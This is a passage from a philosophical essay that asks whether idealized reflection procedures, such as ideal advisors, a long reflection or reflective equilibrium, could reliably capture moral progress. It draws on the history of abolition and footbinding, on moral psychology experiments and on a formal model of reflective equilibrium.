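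Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has kissed many people can't experience another kiss as a person who has never kissed anyone would, so one mind can't sample every possible first kiss. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) quotes his general point that the limitations an idealization removes help shape people's capacity to value things.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a problem about the advisor's character, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of the paper. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity is choosing which capacities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change anyone's tastes. To fully appreciate both lives, an advisor would have to change so completely from one to the other that they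 would have no character of their own from which to prefer either. The planter's advisor, for example, has to appreciate both the planter's pride in his estate and a field hand's fear of the overseer, but may no longer be able to feel the pride after feeling the fear.

The simplest remedy is for the advisor to live the lives one after another and remember them all. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern Branwen outlines Sobel's 1994 paper and calls this the serial version. This version fails for any experience that depends on not having had certain others, because only one life can come first.

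Sobel therefore considers an advisor who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This lets the advisor experience a first kiss as a first in every life. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) describes two difficulties Sobel finds with this proposal. Suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, so the advisor could misjudge the lives they recall. The process might also drive the advisor mad. Designers can't simply require a sane advisor, because perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them would go mad.

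Branwen thinks this second difficulty treats an ideal mind too much like a human one. That seems right, but a sturdier mind doesn't automatically have a point of view. An advisor who remembers the estate both from the great house and from the cane field has two verdicts on it, and still needs some character to choose between them. Norlin doubts that Rosati proves such an advisor impossible, and thinks she shows only that one is hard to imagine.

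Muehlhauser and Williamson themselves suggest keeping the lives separate. They adapt a *parliamentary model* from Nick Bostrom, in which simulated versions of a person develop along different paths and then vote and bargain over what to choose. Each member has to remember only one life, but can't compare it with all the others and so may over- or underrate parts of it. The result also depends on how members are chosen, since a random selection would be mostly mad if most of the person's possible lives would drive them mad.

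Branwen reports that Anton Tupa argues in a doctoral thesis that a good judge doesn't need to live a life to assess it, because he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. He seems to be right about some comparisons. One of Branwen's readers points out that a day with a good book is better than a day of beatings by angry baboons, and nobody has to try both to know this. Much of what is wrong with the planter's estate is about as obvious to anyone who cares about the people on it. Branwen answers that someone who can tell whether one very simple computer program will halt hasn't shown that they can tell for every program. The capture claim covers every improvement, so the easy cases aren't enough to establish it.

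The most promising remedy is to ask less of the advisor. Branwen again compares lives to programs. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can answer every question about what programs do, so if lives can be as complicated as programs, nobody could judge them all without error. But the same reasoning would defeat almost any ethical theory, so he drops the demand for a judge who never errs. Norlin suggests instead that we count a person as fully informed when she knows all that she is capable of knowing.

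A rough ranking of lives is still useful if reflection is only evidence about better values. Muehlhauser and Williamson treat reflection this way when they say that extrapolating a person's volition estimates what that person values but doesn't define it. If reflection instead makes values right, then when the advisor can't rank two lives, it seems that neither is better, although a subjectivist can accept that result. Sobel has since called informed-desire accounts of well-being the most plausible available, without claiming to have answered every objection to them.

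Rosati also asks why people should care what such an advisor wants. To understand a field hand's life, the planter's advisor needs empathy that the planter may lack. The planter might then care no more about the advisor's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people's ideals belong among their motives. A planter who wants to be a just man then has some reason to listen to a more perceptive version of himself, even if his other desires conflict with the advice.

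### Working towards a value one doesn't yet have

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes how people with ideals of this kind get from one set of values to another. Suppose a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, and may have to promise herself a treat for staying awake through a symphony. But she senses that she is missing something in the music, and she treats her boredom as her own failing. Callard calls this *aspiration*, and says the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, which anticipates a value she can't yet fully grasp.

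Callard thinks that many of the changes Paul describes also happen this way, over a long period, as people work at becoming different. That makes them easier to fit into a reflection procedure. The student's vague sense that she is missing something is already a motive, so Williams's kind of deliberation can start from it, and each step gives her a slightly better idea of what she is looking for.

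The music student, though, has a teacher who already loves the music and can tell her when she is getting closer. People who aspire to a value that nobody yet holds have no one to correct them. People also aspire to bad values. A new overseer who flinches at his first flogging may treat the flinch as a weakness and work to become a harder man. Like the student, he is working toward something he only partly understands, and he has experienced overseers to teach him.

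### Having the experience inside the procedure

Defenders of reflection can reply that a procedure can include the experiences themselves, so deliberators don't have to imagine such changes from the outside. In Gloor's thinking environment, a simulated copy of the planter could spend years cutting cane. This largely answers the complaint that people can't learn certain values just by thinking.

But the simulation has to be faithful. A copy who knows that he can leave at any time hasn't learned what it is like to be someone else's property. If the designers remove that knowledge, he can learn what slavery is like, but they will have enslaved someone to find out whether slavery is wrong. Muehlhauser and Williamson raise a similar worry about their parliament, since the simulated people in it might matter morally.

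Someone also has to choose the experiences. The author can't simply pick the ones that lead to improvements, and the planter may never pick the cane field. With unlimited time, the procedure could instead send a copy through every possible life. That would include every experience that teaches people something and every one that corrupts them, so the deliberators would have to decide which of the changed copies to believe.

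### Insight or manipulation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives two examples of how hard this decision is. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She could see the book as brainwashing or as a way to discover a more compelling way to live, and she knows that she would take the second view after reading it. In the other example, people who spend time in a bliss machine come to see that time as the highest good because the machine gives their brains such strong reward signals. A rule against learning through reward would exclude the machine, but travel, good food and romantic love also affect people partly through reward.

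A rule that requires true beliefs and good reasoning wouldn't exclude the novel. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar rule, counting a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person confronts it with facts and logic as thoroughly as possible. Loeb (1995) objects in *Full-information theories of individual good* that theories of this type rely on what information would *cause* people to want. A true sentence can change what someone wants without showing anything wrong with the earlier desire.

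Another test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked with any message. If a speaker could have talked the woman into anything, his success is no sign that he was right. Carlsmith points out that a child's attachment to a home town or family also fails this test, since the child would have loved a different town or family just as much. Some dangerous messages pass the test because they persuade through their content. The egoist novel may well be one of them, and a novel that would turn the planter into an abolitionist may pass for the same reason.

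The procedure could let the deliberators decide for themselves, but the result depends on whether their judgement before or after the change counts. A planter judging beforehand can dismiss the abolitionist novel as brainwashing. But if the later judgement counts, the egoist novel and the bliss machine both pass, as do Paul's vampires. Quarantining the changed copies and questioning them with a perfect lie detector doesn't help much, because a copy converted by the egoist novel will sincerely report that it has learned something.

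In a working note on changes in values, Brewer points out that people can trust that values usually change for the better even if they don't trust a particular process, and suggests that slow change is generally better than fast. A procedure could apply this by allowing only small changes, each of which the person approves beforehand. That might stop a machine that converts people in an afternoon, but it wouldn't stop the overseer from growing more callous with each flogging, because each change is small.

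A better rule might accept a change only if people can still understand the outlook they left behind. Murdoch's mother-in-law can still explain why she once found the young woman common. A planter who has turned against slavery can probably describe his old pride in the estate well enough for other planters to recognise it. Someone fresh from the bliss machine may be unable to say why anyone would leave it to visit a friend. An author could write this rule without knowing what the improvements are, and it would exclude some manipulation. But a clever egoist may remember why altruism appealed to her, so the rule could still allow the novel's influence. The rule might also reject real improvements, since a person who has lost all taste for cruelty may no longer understand what anyone sees in it.

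A moral realist can say that there is a fact about whether the novel's readers have noticed something or lost sight of something, even if no rule detects it. An idealizing subjectivist cannot appeal to such a fact, but still has to say whether the right procedure includes reading the novel. Both need a rule to defend the capture claim. Once a procedure lets people learn by experience, its author has to include the planter's change of heart and exclude the overseer's without writing into the instructions that one is better.

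## Did past moral progress come from deliberation?

The planter of 1750 is imaginary, but many real people in the slave trade had time to examine their consciences. One was John Newton, a slave-ship captain who had turned to Christianity in a storm. Decades of sermons and prayer apparently weren't enough to make him look back on his earlier life with horror. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he did so only once abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

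Cases like this support a historical argument against the capture claim. If people gave up some of their worst practices mainly because others shamed them, organised or rebelled, thinking alone might never have led them to do so.

### Why Britain turned against the slave trade

Most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the transatlantic slave trade at all assumed it could not be changed. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, describes how quickly this view changed. In the late 1780s a small group of activists in London began campaigning against the trade. Within a few years people all over the country were signing petitions, and many had stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution set the campaign back, but Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to abolish slavery itself.

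In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the abolition campaign began when the slave trade was at its height.

Brown's own explanation starts with the American Revolution. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Neither side did much about it at first, but the quarrel made slavery a political question. After the war, people with different aims found abolition useful. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, Quakers wanted to strengthen their identity as a group, and the campaigner Thomas Clarkson wanted to make his name. Brown doesn't think these motives made them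 insincere, but he calls the movement's origins "deeply contingent" and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

This counts against the hope that every society will arrive at abolition if it thinks for long enough. Introducing an interview with Brown, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises his further argument that if abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements should have appeared over the centuries, but only one ever lasted. This is reasonable evidence, but it is weak after about 1815, because Britain then used its navy and diplomats to push other countries into abolition, and nobody can tell which of them would have abolished slavery without that pressure.

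Brown also says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, which seems too strong. Enslaved people in Haiti had freed themselves in a revolution and founded an independent state by 1804, three years before Britain banned the slave trade.

### What argument left standing

Elizabeth Anderson treats struggles like these as a way of discovering what is right. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview, she describes the principles of right and wrong as those that everyone could accept together. If she is right, philosophers can't discover these principles alone, because they don't know what other people can accept. People who live under a rule have to show whether they accept it. Anderson calls this *contention*, which includes complaining about the rules, demanding different ones, and obstructing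 the existing ones.

She argues that the usual methods of moral philosophy worked badly in the debate over American slavery. Abolitionists and defenders of slavery could agree on the Golden Rule and on human equality before God and still disagree about what those principles implied. Asking masters to imagine changing places with their slaves didn't settle the matter either. Reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favour the abolitionists, because white abolitionists shared many authoritarian, biblical and racist premises with their opponents.

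Slaveholders also wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers weren't moving south in numbers to be enslaved. Slaves who stayed on the plantations broke tools, walked off without a pass, and killed and roasted their masters' pigs. She counts each act as evidence that they didn't accept their enslavement.

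Her most useful example is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who held that slavery violated human rights yet wanted most slaves to wait decades for their freedom. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* retells Anderson's account of his reasoning. Condorcet imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge. He also imagined that their masters, whose rapes and murders he knew about, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. But he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because denying those rights was an injustice.

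Anderson blames his privilege and his isolation from the people he was writing about. That is plausible, but her comparison with his feminism is itself an argument from consistency. An honest critic could have made that argument to him at the time, without anyone rebelling, and most reflection procedures could include honest critics. But the critic couldn't have shown him how freed people would behave.

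People had to try different rules to find out whether they could live with the consequences. Anderson follows the philosopher John Dewey in recommending such trials, called *experiments in living*. Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) treats the end of slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments of this kind.

Many freed people stopped growing sugar, grew food for themselves, and refused to work the old hours. White abolitionists misread this as a sign that the freed people weren't fit for freedom. The freed people needed to eat, had injuries to recover from, and wanted time with their families. They were also living by the ideal of being one's own boss, which their white critics claimed to admire. Anderson argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of their work helped shape how others understood freedom.

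A good reflection procedure could supply much of this evidence. If the planter gets true answers to factual questions, he can learn how many slaves run away and what freed people do with their time. Getting him to take criticism seriously is harder. Anderson says that the powerful can shut out criticism as long as it doesn't interrupt their lives, and that white Southerners who defended segregation were happy to sit and talk indefinitely. The planter might listen politely to his formerly enslaved critics and still dismiss what they say. The procedure could take away his estate while he reflects, but he would know that he was getting it back.

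### Did people already know that slavery was wrong?

Brown and Tam both doubt that slavery survived because Britons failed to see anything wrong with it. Brown says it doesn't take much moral insight to object to treating a person as a thing. In his view, people in the eighteenth century saw slavery as many people now see eating meat. They knew it was cruel and carried on because everyone else did. His work is largely about the gap between holding a moral view and acting on it, and he thinks ethical views rarely move people to act.

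Tam thinks a social norm filled that gap. Britons felt bound to one another by a shared commitment to national honour, which long gave them a reason to support the slave trade even if they disliked it. Abolitionists succeeded by persuading them that the trade dishonoured Britain. Tam calls this "We"-reasoning, because people ask what *we* should do as members of a group, and distinguishes it from reasoning about morality in general.

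She also objects that Anderson's account of contention doesn't fit the campaign against the slave trade. Most of the people who founded the societies, signed the petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons. They spoke on behalf of slaves in the colonies, who had no equal or direct part in the movement.

Anderson's account fits the act of 1833 better. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article in the *American Historical Review*, describes how officials' efforts to make slavery milder after 1807 encouraged enslaved people to take complaints of abuse to magistrates. By the 1820s, enslaved people across the empire were petitioning collectively and in public. Their case files reached London, where abolitionists used them to demand immediate emancipation. The article concludes that these complaints weakened the slaveholders' power and helped push Parliament to pass the act, which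 provided for the gradual freeing of 800,000 people.

The view that Britons already knew slavery was wrong helps defenders of the capture claim, which covers only improvements in values. If most Britons already condemned the trade, then in 1807 they mainly began to act on that belief. A procedure that returned "slavery is wrong" would have captured the relevant value, and politics, honour and ambition would mostly explain why Britons came to comply with it.

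But condemning slavery was far from believing in equality. Brown says almost every European opponent of slavery believed in some form of racial inferiority. Nearly all expected freed people to keep working, and none really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Anderson makes a similar point about white abolitionists, who tended to see slavery as a matter of cruelty and hardship and so offered pity and protection. Black abolitionists told them to aim for full political and legal rights.

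That is a disagreement about values, and people who had thought hard about slavery took the wrong side. Reflection probably could have taught a British shopkeeper that slavery was cruel, but we have much less reason to think it would have taught him to see a field hand as his political equal, unless field hands were there to argue with him.

### Footbinding and honour

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives honour an even larger role in *The Honor Code* (2010). According to Heng's summary in *Moral change* (2024), Appiah holds that a desire for honour helped end duelling among English aristocrats, footbinding in China, and Atlantic slavery.

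For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet tightly to keep them small. This was very painful and often left women barely able to walk. The argument that the custom caused suffering was familiar, and any mother with bound feet knew that suffering from experience. In the late nineteenth century, reformers began to present the custom as a national embarrassment. In 1898 Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing made foreigners ridicule China more. Families also joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. This helped because parents who gave up the custom on their own had reason to fear that nobody would marry their daughter.

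Fear of ridicule is a poor guide to what is right. If foreigners had laughed at the Chinese for teaching girls to read, the same concern for honour could have led them to close schools. Heng notes that in Pakistan, people still appeal to honour to justify killing women. Honour can get people to change, but they need some other way to tell whether the change is for the better.

A procedure of reflection could have used the old argument against footbinding to conclude that the practice was wrong. Parents already cared about their daughters and could see that the binding hurt them, so deliberators would mainly have needed to imagine a China in which parents could stop without ruining a girl's prospects. Although honour ended footbinding where argument had failed, the case is a weak counterexample to the claim that reflection can capture all moral progress. Families needed the pledges and the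 embarrassment to act, but probably not to see that it would be better not to cripple their children.

### Reasoning as a direct or an indirect cause

Some people did change their minds about slavery because of an argument. In 1785 Clarkson entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, and won it, but the research left him unable to drop the subject.

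Arguments also removed some of slavery's defences. One old justification was that slaves were captives from a just war who would otherwise have died. Brown says eighteenth-century critics made this look like a convenient fiction. He is also more willing now than when he wrote his book to believe that new ways of thinking deepened existing objections to slavery.

In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) distinguish two ways reasoning could cause moral progress, and how much such examples prove depends on which one they illustrate. Reasoning is a *direct* cause if enough people reason their way to better beliefs for the change to add up across society. It is an *indirect* cause if only a few people do so and the rest follow because of prestige, conformity, rhetoric, or legal and economic pressure. Clarkson's essay looks like part of an indirect cause, because he reasoned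 his way to a conclusion and then spent years organising people who had never read the essay.

Most philosophers and psychologists who credit reasoning with moral progress think it causes that progress directly. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell have worked out the most detailed version of this view. They think people engage in *consistency reasoning*, in which they notice that they have judged two similar cases differently and revise the judgment that is harder to defend. For example, an Englishman who was outraged when North African pirates enslaved English sailors might start to question the Liverpool merchants' trade in enslaved Africans. Kumar and Campbell expect such reasoning to lead towards equality when people also have accurate beliefs about one another.

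Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody knows whether past moral progress came from deliberation. Suppose that in an English town of 1,000 people, 300 learn the truth about slave ships in the 1780s, and 300 turn against the trade. They may not be the same 300. Even if they are, some may have turned against the trade first and then looked for pamphlets about it. Or both changes may have a common cause, such as a new minister whom everyone wants to please. To show that reasoning changed people's minds, a historian would also have to rule out sympathy, guilt and anger, which the same facts could easily have produced. Rehren and Blunden know of no historical case with records that could settle these questions.

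They set aside reasoning as an indirect cause, so their criticism doesn't apply to it. This matters because the capture claim doesn't require whole populations to reason. If a few people could conclude by reasoning that slavery should be abolished, a procedure of reflection could in principle reach the same conclusion, however everyone else came to accept it. But the procedure has to do this reliably. Slaveholders in the American South argued with abolitionists for decades, and most of them kept their slaves until the Civil War.

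### What experiments on reflection have found

Psychologists can avoid some of the historian's difficulties by controlling who reflects. So far, their results don't suggest that a little reflection changes people's moral judgments much. In 2022, Rehren reviewed experiments that encouraged people to think carefully about moral questions or made it harder for them to do so. Most found no significant effect on people's judgments. He also combined the results of the largest group of these studies, in which people judged whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, he found no evidence that reflection made people more favourable to the sacrifice.

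Kumar and Campbell rely on studies in which people judge two such dilemmas one after the other. In one study, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, seeing the more disturbing case first moved the average rating of the other case by half a point on a seven-point scale. Kumar and Campbell take this shift as a sign that people try to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden reply that psychologists have other explanations for the shift. They add that it is less than a tenth of the scale, whereas someone who comes to see slavery as unjust has moved most of the way across the scale.

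Small shifts could still add up if people reasoned about the same question repeatedly and kept each gain. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that follows people long enough to find out. Almost 80% of the published studies in Rehren's review used sacrificial dilemmas, from which we may learn little about how people think about race or slavery. A defender of reflection can add that a few minutes in a laboratory are a poor substitute for the centuries that Christiano or MacAskill have in mind.

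Research on contact between groups has found larger and more encouraging effects, but they don't seem to come mainly from reasoning. People who spend time with members of another group tend to become less prejudiced against them, and the main reasons seem to be that they feel less anxious and more sympathetic. Learning facts about the group seems to matter less. Some of the correlation may run the other way, since people who are already less prejudiced are more willing to mix. But if the usual explanation is even partly right, meeting former slaves would have helped Condorcet more than better information about them.

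Rehren and Blunden cite evidence that moral arguments have quite limited power to change people's moral beliefs. They also cite an experiment on charitable giving in which Schwitzgebel and two colleagues compared philosophical arguments with stories. They take it as some evidence that when moral arguments do work, it isn't mainly because they get people to reason.

However large these effects are, a change of attitude is not itself progress. A story that made readers kinder to refugees and one that made them more hostile could produce shifts of the same size on a questionnaire. Researchers have to make their own moral judgment to call either shift an improvement. In the sacrificial dilemmas, philosophers don't even agree on which direction would be better.

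### Progress without anyone working it out

In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer thinks that moral progress happens mainly in institutions, not in individual minds. He argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement, although it has no final destination and can reverse. He explains this bias by cultural evolution. Each generation passes on some of its norms and institutions and drops others, and he thinks the ones passed on tend to be morally better.

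Many things can drive moral progress. As societies grow, more people have to cooperate, and over time more of them do so on fair terms. New science discredits claims about differences between groups. Social movements demand equality, and people who try new ways of living together show that the old rules weren't inevitable. Laws and institutions then preserve the gains. Most people in Britain today reject slavery without having had to work out why.

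On this view, a society can have better norms than any of its members could have designed or fully explained. This is a difficulty for a procedure such as HCH, which draws on only one person's judgment, but less so for a process that lasts for generations and lets people try out new institutions. Sauer's account also doesn't rule out that people could recognise the improvements by reflecting on them afterwards.

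Sauer's drivers of moral progress can also work in the wrong direction. Growing maritime trade brought Europeans into contact with far more strangers, but European traders also used it to transport around twelve million Africans across the Atlantic, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*. Sauer takes his motto from the essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson, who wrote that "things refuse to be mismanaged for long", but people kept slaves for thousands of years. Sauer can fairly reply that he claims only a tendency, and that abolition has lasted. Still, a tendency compatible with thousands of years of slavery offers little reassurance about any particular mistake people may be making now.

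### Would a long reflection lose touch with the world?

If outside pressure corrected past errors, the long reflection that Ord and MacAskill propose might remove the pressure that makes moral thinking improve. Critics point out that people used to suffer for being wrong. Hunters with false beliefs about animals went hungry, and merchants who misjudged their customers went bankrupt. If people no longer have to compete or expand, ideas may spread because they are pleasant to believe or because believers punish doubters. If the economy stops growing, one group can gain only at the expense of another, so people may use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share.

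Gloor adds that competition may stop people from adopting values they could never bring themselves to live by. (He also allows that people might reflect more carefully without it.)

One reply is that war and commerce don't reward people for being right about morality. The slave trade was profitable, and the strongest navy in the world protected it. A merchant who realised it was wrong gained no advantage over his rivals. Critics can answer that practical work trains people to think carefully, and that they can then apply the same habits to ethics. Perhaps it does, but slave merchants thought carefully about prices, winds and insurance and still traded in slaves.

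The long reflection can also include more than academic discussion. MacAskill wants many different societies to exist side by side, with fairly free migration between them, because where people choose to move is some evidence of which societies are better. Anderson makes the same kind of inference from slaves who escaped to the North.

Migration is an imperfect guide, though. A society might be pleasant only because it lives off its neighbours' work. MacAskill also considers rules to stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. The most attractive country might then have to turn migrants away, and their choices would stop providing evidence when it would be most informative.

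Anderson's account suggests a deeper problem. The pressure that she thinks corrected errors about slavery came from the people who suffered under it, who disrupted other people's lives. A long reflection has to keep the peace for centuries, and the arrangements that prevent a catastrophe could also keep an oppressed group in its place. Its designers could protect strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience in advance, but those protections would not cover a war like the Haitian Revolution. Allowing every rebellion would defeat the purpose of a long reflection, and to allow only just ones, the designers would already have to know which causes were just.

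### What causal history can show

None of this proves that reflection couldn't have led people to reject slavery. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because a mould got into one of his dishes, but a systematic search for substances that kill bacteria could have found it too. Most people who thought about slavery in 1750 did so under poor conditions. They had false information, their friends agreed with them, and some would have lost a fortune if it ended. The capture claim is about what would happen under good conditions, which people have never had.

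History still gives some evidence about it. Suppose a woman is 70% confident that good reflection alone would reliably lead people to improvements like abolition. Even if it would, she expects most actual improvements to come about through struggle, because people so rarely reflect well. She puts the chance of that at 80% for any given case. If good reflection would *not* reliably get there, she puts it at 95%. Then she learns that abolition came about largely through struggle. Her confidence should fall to

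(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.66.

The numbers are invented, but a drop of this size seems about right for one case. Five independent cases would bring her down to roughly 50%. But independent cases are hard to find. Campaigners for women's rights learned a great deal from abolitionists, and philosophers who write about moral progress may choose dramatic struggles over quiet changes.

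A moral mistake should also count for more against reflection when the person who made it had good conditions for reflecting. Newton earned his living from the slave trade for years, so his failure to see through it is weak evidence of what he would have concluded with nothing at stake. Condorcet's mistake is harder for a defender of reflection to explain, because he had education, leisure, goodwill and the right principle, and still thought that slaves should wait decades for their freedom. But he lacked contact with enslaved people who could answer him as equals, and we have little reason to expect a procedure without such contact to do better than he did.

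## Would different runs of a procedure reach the same values?

Suppose the planter goes through a reflection procedure twice, starting with the same values and with the same facts and critics available. The first time, he becomes an abolitionist. The second time, he hears his critics in a different order and ends up with a better defence of slavery than he had before. If that can happen, "what he would conclude on reflection" doesn't refer to a single set of values.

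This is a problem for the capture claim, which requires a procedure to return improvements reliably. A moral realist thinks that at most one of the two planters is right about slavery. If only half the runs produce that planter, the procedure does not reliably capture abolition. An idealizing subjectivist needs the procedure to settle what the planter's better values are, but it gives two answers. Some differences between runs are harmless, though. If one run leaves the planter fonder of music and another leaves him fonder of gardening, neither has missed an improvement.

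A person's values might also never settle. The forum post *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* suggests that someone who keeps revisiting old arguments could move between several sets of conclusions indefinitely.

### Do people already have values for reflection to find?

Carlsmith argues that human values aren't already settled in the way the next digit of pi is, although people who expect different runs to agree often think of reflection as working out something settled. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a particular part of its design. Anyone could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then look at that part to check that its goal hadn't changed.

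Humans have no separate part that records their values. They have desires, habits, principles and feelings that conflict with one another, and an idealizing subjectivist says that their true values are whatever a good idealization would make of this mixture. So a designer can't test a procedure by checking whether it has preserved the person's values, because there is no separate record of them to compare the result with until the procedure has finished.

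It is tempting to think that full information would settle the conflicts. It does correct mistakes about how to get what one wants, such as Fred's request for the wrong box in Yudkowsky's example. But suppose the planter is torn between loyalty to the family estate and pity for the people who work it. He could know everything about both and still have to decide which matters more. Carlsmith's point is that if facts can't tell people what to want for its own sake, then having all the facts won't do so either. (A moral realist can reply that some of the facts are moral ones, but an idealizing subjectivist can't.)

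Paul Christiano argues that because a person isn't a single coherent agent, different ways of idealizing someone could balance their conflicting desires differently. He thinks this is easier to see in groups, where the early steps of a reform can change who holds power over the later ones.

Carlsmith also doubts that people would recognise a fully informed version of themselves. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns compute something that ordinary Joe has no concept for, and that galaxy Joe describes as a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe could use the same resources to create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him this would be a terrible mistake. Ordinary Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has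 seen something precious or has become an alien.

Carlsmith adds that people deciding whether to put down a dog wouldn't think of consulting a galaxy-sized mind that had grown out of the dog. He wonders why the human case should be different, but admits that this is more a hazy worry than a precise objection. Galaxy Joe's strangeness is weak evidence that he has gone wrong. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain things that would horrify people today, and a planter of 1750 might find his abolitionist self fairly alien too. The strangeness becomes a serious problem if the same man could grow into many galaxy Joes who want different things. He would find each of them incomprehensible, so he couldn't tell by looking at them which one to trust.

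### When the order of two cases decides the result

*Path dependence* means that the final values depend on the order in which people learned or considered things. It can arise even when two runs contain the same information, as an invented example shows.

Let principle A be that nobody may own another person. The planter has a confidence of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in its denial. He will consider two cases. In one, a captain kidnaps a free girl and sells her, and this raises his confidence in A by 0.2. In the other, a starving man sells himself to a kind master to feed his family, and this lowers it by 0.2. When the planter's confidence in a principle is above 0.6, he keeps the principle and dismisses any case that conflicts with it.

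| Order | Start | After the first case | After the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapped girl, then starving man | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Starving man, then kidnapped girl | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If he hears about the girl first, he is already fairly confident in A when he comes to the starving man. He dismisses the man's case, perhaps because he decides that hunger made the bargain unfair. If he hears about the man first, his confidence in the *denial* of A rises to 0.7. He then dismisses the girl's case, perhaps because he decides that the captain's crime was kidnapping and had nothing to do with ownership. Either explanation would sound reasonable to him.

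Without the rule, either order would end at 0.5. But some rule of this kind is hard to avoid, because wide reflective equilibrium lets people give up a judgment about a case when it conflicts with something they believe more firmly. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would solve the problem for two cases but not for a long series of them. Suppose each new case is equally likely to favour either side, and again moves his confidence by 0.2. Starting from 0.5, two cases in a row on the same side would take him to 0.9 or 0.1, and he would then dismiss everything from the other side. Each pair of cases has a one in two chance of doing this. After ten cases, the chance that he is still listening to both sides is

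(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%.

The person reflecting is as likely to have stopped listening to one side as to the other. Longer reflection makes him more certain, but it doesn't make his conclusion easier to predict.

A designer could tell the planter not to dismiss anything until he has heard every case, and then to weigh them all together. The order would then no longer matter, but only if the cases didn't affect him before he weighed them. Years spent running an estate or cutting cane change how a person hears the next case. In Gloor's thinking environment, copies of the planter could instead go through the material in different orders and compare their conclusions, which would reveal the path dependence. The copies would still disagree, and someone would have to decide what to do about it.

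Real people show order effects too, even professional philosophers. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person in one dilemma, and by pushing someone in front of it in the other. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups', and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

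In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

These effects were modest shifts in questionnaire answers, and the experiments don't show how long they last. A philosopher who thinks about trolleys for thirty years will have considered both cases many times in both orders, so the effects may well cancel out. The effect on principles is more worrying because people use principles to judge later cases, which is how a shift of 0.2 became permanent in the planter's example.

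### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

In the planter's example, the order of the cases matters because he hears them one at a time. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a computer model of the method, and in this model a person can see everything at once. The model contains a fixed list of sentences about some topic, their negations, and a fixed record of which sentences follow from which. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. A *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list.

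The model scores every combination of commitments and theory on three things:

- *Account* is how closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
- *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies from how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how well the commitments preserve the ones the person started with.

The overall score is a weighted sum,

*Z* = *α*ₐ × account + *α*ₛ × systematicity + *α*f × faithfulness,

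where the three weights add up to 1. The person first keeps their commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. Then they keep the theory fixed and choose the best commitments. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything, and they break ties at random. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls along the way and that the process always stops.

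The procedure can stop short of the best combination because the person changes only one half of it at a time. Similarly, someone who rearranges a bedroom by moving either the bed or the desk, but never both at once, can reach a layout that neither move improves, even though swapping the two would.

In small examples, the model usually stops at a best-scoring state. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random sets of starting commitments about seven sentences, and 95% of the stopping points were best-scoring states. When they took four chosen examples and varied the weights at random 500 times, the figure was 88%. The fit was perfect, meaning that the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, in 75% of the best-scoring states in the first set and 65% in the second.

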